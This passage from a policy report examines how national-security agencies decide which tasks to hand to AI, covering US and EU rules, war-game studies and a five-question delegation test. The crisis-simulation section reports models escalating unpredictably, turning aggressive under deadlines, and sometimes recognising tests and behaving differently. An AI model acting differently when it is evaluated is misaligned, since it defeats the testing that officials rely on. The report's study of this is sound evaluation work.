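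Detecting a gradual loss of skill takes many cases. An agency would need about 820 unaided cases from before the tool arrived and another 820 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Poland. No single analyst will do that many in an exercise, so the agency should pool a whole team's results and start collecting them before it introduces the tool. Having linguists translate a small share of letters without the tool every week would supply those cases and keep the linguists in practice.

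The length of the exercise also matters. If the Polish doctors' decline came from a temporary habit, a one-day exercise would measure people's performance at its lowest, while two weeks without AI could show whether it recovers.

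## Deciding what to delegate: current rules and a working test

A fallback exercise shows whether an organisation can take a task back from a machine, but somebody first has to decide which tasks to hand over. Government rules help with part of that decision, but they mostly cover who is responsible and what testing is required, and leave each agency to choose the tasks.

### US rules for national security agencies

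President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. It required a framework for managing the risks of AI in national security, according to ExecutiveGov's *White House Releases National Security Memorandum on AI*. The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone. It also required them to keep a human in the steps critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

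Other bans applied only if an agency skipped a safeguard. Agencies could use AI to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, but only after rigorous testing and with trained staff overseeing the estimate. They could circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output if they gave readers sufficient warning.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance". Its list of bans is shorter, covering censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. The public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons or warnings on AI-written analysis, though a promised classified annex may. Congress also passed a statement of policy in December 2024 that calls for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

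The rule to warn readers when AI had generated a report was useful and easy to follow. The CIA has already generated an intelligence report without human help, and readers who don't know a report was produced this way can't judge how much checking it needs. Agencies can keep labelling such reports even though the memorandum no longer requires it.

NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be tested. They must be reliable, hold up outside their intended conditions and be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's results and take corrective action. This standard of control is sensible for translation, where a linguist can correct mistakes later, but too weak for air strikes, because corrective action can't undo deaths.

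The memorandum also changes who tests AI models. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, explains in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, that the Biden administration sent the most advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing. The national security agencies will now test the models themselves and write the testing into contracts. They can test a model on secret documents, which outsiders can't. But the agencies that judge whether a model is ready have also been ordered to adopt it quickly, so they need evaluators whose careers don't depend on approving it.

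Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for how their staff use AI. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who also worked on the aircraft-identification experiments, finds this consistent with Biden's policy. He sees more continuity than change overall, but doubts that people will trust this White House to apply the policy responsibly. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting caution first to putting speed first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights.

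Accountability gives a commander a reason to ask for good evidence, but it doesn't help anyone notice a wrong name in a translation. The memorandum sets no maximum error rate and never mentions automation bias. It orders a training curriculum that covers AI's limitations, but training alone is a weak safeguard.

More detailed rules were due by September 3, 2026, in a separate policy for AI in national security systems. The policy's status is unclear.

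### Weapons and software that recommends targets

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose current published version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described the revision as still pending in late July, and no new version appears to have been published by early December.

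The 2023 directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Testers must test each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further input from the operator.

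Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, don't need this review. Tan points out that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of policy, so the same hardware could choose its own targets if the policy changed.

The directive covers only weapons. Maven recommends targets but doesn't fire at them, so it seems to fall outside the directive. This is a serious gap, because a crew following a wrong recommendation can do the same damage as a weapon that picks the wrong target.

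Some members of Congress want to close the gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to AI that influences operational planning or the choice of targets or weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said that human planning teams have built-in checks because their members know different things, while it is almost impossible to see how an AI reached its decision. Senator Gallego (2026) has also asked the Pentagon which of its staff deal with civilian harm from AI-enabled decision-support systems, which recommend an option for a person to accept or reject.

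A Senate committee's bill would write the phrase about human judgment into law, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't explain what that judgment would involve. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name could claim to have exercised it. It would be easier to enforce the bill's other requirements, that the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress.

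### Civilian agencies, the EU and Australia

US civilian agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it and train its operators. They must also provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using any system that doesn't, unless they get a waiver.

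An American version of Robodebt would very likely count as high-impact. Testing on cases where officials already had fortnightly payslips would have exposed the averaging error, and an appeal would have let a wrongly billed student get the bill corrected. NSPM-11 calls for similar rules in national security "to the extent appropriate", which leaves wide discretion to depart from them.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it (which the Act calls "automation bias"), disregard its output and stop it. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric data, two qualified people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions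 for police and border authorities.

Knowing that an AI system can be wrong is a weak safeguard against following its mistakes. The students in the flight simulator knew that their aid could be wrong, and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A second reviewer may not catch the error either, because two people comparing the same similar-looking faces can make the same mistake. Giving overseers the power to disregard the output helps more, provided their employer allows them enough time to use it.

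Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postpones this to December 2, 2027 for uses such as policing and welfare, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force used an army's facial recognition system, the police would have to follow the Act but the army wouldn't.

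Australian government guidance from 2025 permits staff to enter information marked OFFICIAL, which covers routine work, into public AI tools, but nothing marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive or higher. The rule is quick to apply if the markings are right, but it doesn't stop staff from entering a set of routine documents that together reveal something sensitive.

### The case for faster adoption

Delaying the use of AI also does harm, although nobody investigates a warning that went unread. In the earlier example, software helped linguists find 88 more important messages among 100,000. If 100,000 messages arrived every month, six months of extra testing would mean missing 528 important messages, one of which might have contained the date of an attack.

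Excessive secrecy does similar harm. DefenseScoop reported that a memo launching the Pentagon's classification pilot described outdated procedures as "endangering" the department's mission. An allied patrol can't avoid a minefield if the map is classified above its officers' clearance. Faster marking and review could get the map to them.

Adversaries are adopting AI too, and the White House contends that they do so with little regard for human oversight. If an enemy can find and attack a field headquarters within an hour, an army that takes a day to approve moving it will lose it, no matter how carefully the army reviews the decision. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes a growing view inside the White House that security agencies are moving too slowly.

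People also make terrible mistakes without AI, as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade showed. A fair test therefore compares AI with the staff who do the job now, including when they are tired. AI is also easier to retest, because engineers can fix an error and run the same 1,000 cases again, whereas an analyst would remember them.

These are strong arguments for using AI to translate, search and sort material that would often go unread otherwise. The argument about adversaries is weaker as a general reason for speed, because it applies only to tasks where delay is a disadvantage. For example, an enemy's use of fast but inaccurate targeting software does not justify adopting software that makes the same errors.

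Retired Air Force general Bill Bender told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". But he warned against controls that constrain AI unnecessarily, and he expects the hard part will be loosening them quickly enough as the technology improves. A rule based on a 2024 model's error rate could easily keep a much better 2026 model out of use.

### Is deployment outrunning evaluation?

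The deadlines in NSPM-11 support critics who say agencies are adopting AI too quickly. Agencies had 120 days both to prepare for rapid adoption of the most advanced models and to submit standard testing methods for review, so an agency could have a new model ready for use before it had an approved way to test it. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence act for fiscal 2026 also required the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models it was already using.

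The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a November 30 memo sets a deadline of October 1, 2027 for the command to reach initial capability. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation. The deadline adds pressure to have weapons ready, but it applies to the organisation and doesn't show that any particular weapon will skip its tests.

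An agency can adopt new models quickly and still test them if it pays for enough testers. Testing a model on 20 tasks would take one expert about 200 working days, or ten experts about a month. An agency that wants a new model every month needs to hire those ten experts before it promises that schedule.

An agency can also test a tool while the old method continues. The software ranks each day's messages, but linguists choose what to read as before, without seeing the ranking. Afterwards, the agency has them read some of the messages that only the software picked. This makes waiting less harmful, because the linguists find some of the important messages they would otherwise have missed.

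### What crisis simulations imply for testing

Simulated international crises have produced evidence for both sides of this argument. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries and choose among actions ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. All five models tested, which are now far out of date, tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict.

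In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the game with small changes to how users set up and instructed the model. The changes needed no technical skill and substantially reduced escalation. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

A model's tendency to escalate can change with its instructions. If a few words can make it calmer, a few others could make it more aggressive, perhaps when a frightened official rewrites the instructions. A test result therefore applies only to the model and instructions tested. An agency should lock the instructions it has tested and repeat the test before adopting any change.

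Deadlines can also change a model's behaviour. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) pitted newer models against each other in simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when the game had a deadline. A test without a deadline would not have shown this. Models also sometimes recognise that they are in a test and behave differently, so a test should use documents and time limits like those of the real job.

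Less escalation isn't always better. A model that always recommended restraint would score perfectly in these games but give bad advice when a real invasion began. The games measure what a model tends to recommend, but they can't show whether its recommendations would have worked.

### Five questions to ask about a task

An agency can compare very different tasks by asking the same questions about each:

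1. Is the AI more accurate than the present method on this task?
2. Can somebody detect its errors?
3. Can somebody reverse them?
4. May the system hold the data?
5. Can the work continue without it?

If the answer to question 4 is no, the agency has to find another system, however good this one is. If the answer to question 5 is no, the agency needs a backup before it starts. The first three questions are harder because they depend on each other.

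Let e be a method's error rate, and r the share of its errors that somebody catches while there is still time to put them right. If errors from either method do equal harm, the AI does less harm than the present method when:

e(AI) × (1 − r(AI)) < e(present) × (1 − r(present))

Suppose staff get 4% of cases wrong and colleagues correct three-quarters of those errors in time, leaving 1% of cases wrong. A model gets only 2% wrong, but its errors are more plausible and colleagues correct just a quarter of them, leaving 1.5% of cases wrong. The model makes half as many errors as the staff, but 50% more errors remain after checking. The agency could help colleagues catch more of the model's errors by linking each claim to its source, or it could keep using staff. Whether each check is worthwhile also depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

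People can sometimes leave irreversible decisions to a machine. A mistake by the flight computer that controls an F/A-18 during a catapult launch can't be undone, but the navy has a record of many launches, and each one clearly succeeded or failed. An agency can build a similar record for a task that repeats often and has a clear result, but rarely for a judgment about an enemy's plans.

A job usually contains several tasks with different answers, so it helps to break the job up first:

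| Question | Sorting captured leaflets | Classifying a new weapon's documents | Approving a strike on a building |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate? | Probably, if most would go unread | Unknown for the first decisions | Unknown, with few confirmed results |
| Errors detectable? | Yes in chosen leaflets, by sampling in the rest | Often only after a leak | Only with independent, recent evidence |
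| Errors reversible? | Usually | Until a document leaves the programme | No |
| Data allowed? | On an accredited system | Only at the highest likely level | Yes, but the approver needs access too |
| Can work continue? | Yes, slowly | Yes | Yes, with fewer strikes |

### Sorting captured leaflets

Suppose soldiers find 40,000 leaflets in a warehouse. A linguist who can skim 400 a day would need 100 days, so without software most of the leaflets will probably go unread. Software that picks which ones the linguist reads only has to do better than chance to be useful.

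The agency could test the AI on an older collection that linguists have already read, in the same language and from similar groups, with at least a hundred leaflets they judged important. A random sample of 500 leaflets would be less useful because, if one leaflet in a hundred matters, it will contain only about five important ones.

Mistakes are mostly reversible because the leaflets stay in storage. If analysts later learn that a certain slogan identifies a splinter group, they can re-sort everything that afternoon. The exception is a leaflet with a time-sensitive warning, such as one telling residents to avoid the market on Friday. The software should therefore put any leaflet that mentions a date or a place at the top, even if this produces many false alarms, and a linguist should read those leaflets the same day.

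The group printed the leaflets for the public, so their text isn't secret. But somebody may have written a phone number on the back of one, and a record of where soldiers found the leaflets could reveal an operation. Soldiers should therefore scan them into an accredited system instead of photographing them with a personal phone and using a public translation app.

With those precautions, the agency can hand over the sorting now. Waiting for a nearly perfect model would be a mistake because the current method leaves most of the pile unread.

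### Classifying a new weapon's documents

Somebody has to decide which facts about a new weapon are secret before anyone can mark its documents consistently. There are no past decisions about that weapon to test an AI model against. A classification guide for an older missile may help with a new one, but the new missile's most sensitive feature is likely to be something the older one lacked.

This first decision legally belongs to an authorised official, and the five questions give a practical reason to keep it there. If the official gives the range too low a classification, nobody may notice the mistake until an enemy has used the figure. Officials can still use a model to search public sources for what is already known, or to draft arguments that a proposed secret doesn't need protection. Those arguments are a good check on officials' habit of classifying too much.

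Once the official has written a guide, software can apply it to thousands of documents. Tools such as the Pentagon's ACME are most useful for this step. The software should name the guide entry behind each marking so that a reviewer can check the match quickly.

The system must be approved for the highest classification level the information might reach, because the work begins before anyone has settled the level. If the work began on a Secret network and the range turned out to be Top Secret, there would be a spill.

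Mistakes are easiest to fix while documents are still inside the programme. The agency can therefore let software mark internal drafts with light checks, then have a person review each document before it goes to a contractor, an ally or the public. This focuses reviewers' time on the final check before release, when mistakes can still be corrected.

### Approving a strike

Some of the work before a strike is easy to test. To check software that finds missile launchers in satellite photographs, testers can park launchers in known places, cover some with nets and count how many the software finds. A claim that a building is a militia's headquarters is much harder to check, because the military may never learn who was inside.

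A strike can't be undone, so any error has to be caught beforehand. The reviewer needs evidence that didn't come from the same database as the recommendation, such as a photograph from that week, and permission to see it. If the case for a strike rests on an informant's report in a compartment the approving officer can't access, the officer has to trust the software's summary. Someone with access should make the decision instead.

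Commanders can also work out how many targets their staff can review. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, ten teams working around the clock can review 480 targets a day. A commander who wants 1,000 has to find more teams or accept fewer strikes, because shortening the reviews would turn them into a formality.

Software can safely have more power to delay a strike than to approve one. It could search maps, recent images and local news for signs of a school or clinic, and hold the strike until an officer had dealt with each warning. A false warning about a fixed building usually delays the strike by a few hours. If the target is a mobile launcher about to fire, the same delay could get people killed, so the commander needs a quick way to overrule the hold.

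When a missile is incoming, however, waiting is the mistake that can't be undone. Directive 3000.09 therefore exempts from the special senior review operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden attacks by firing at equipment, such as missiles. A person still makes the most important decisions, but has to make them earlier, by choosing what the system may shoot at, where and for how long. Officers could have narrowed the Patriot battery's criteria in this way before the 2003 war, when they had far more than a minute to decide.
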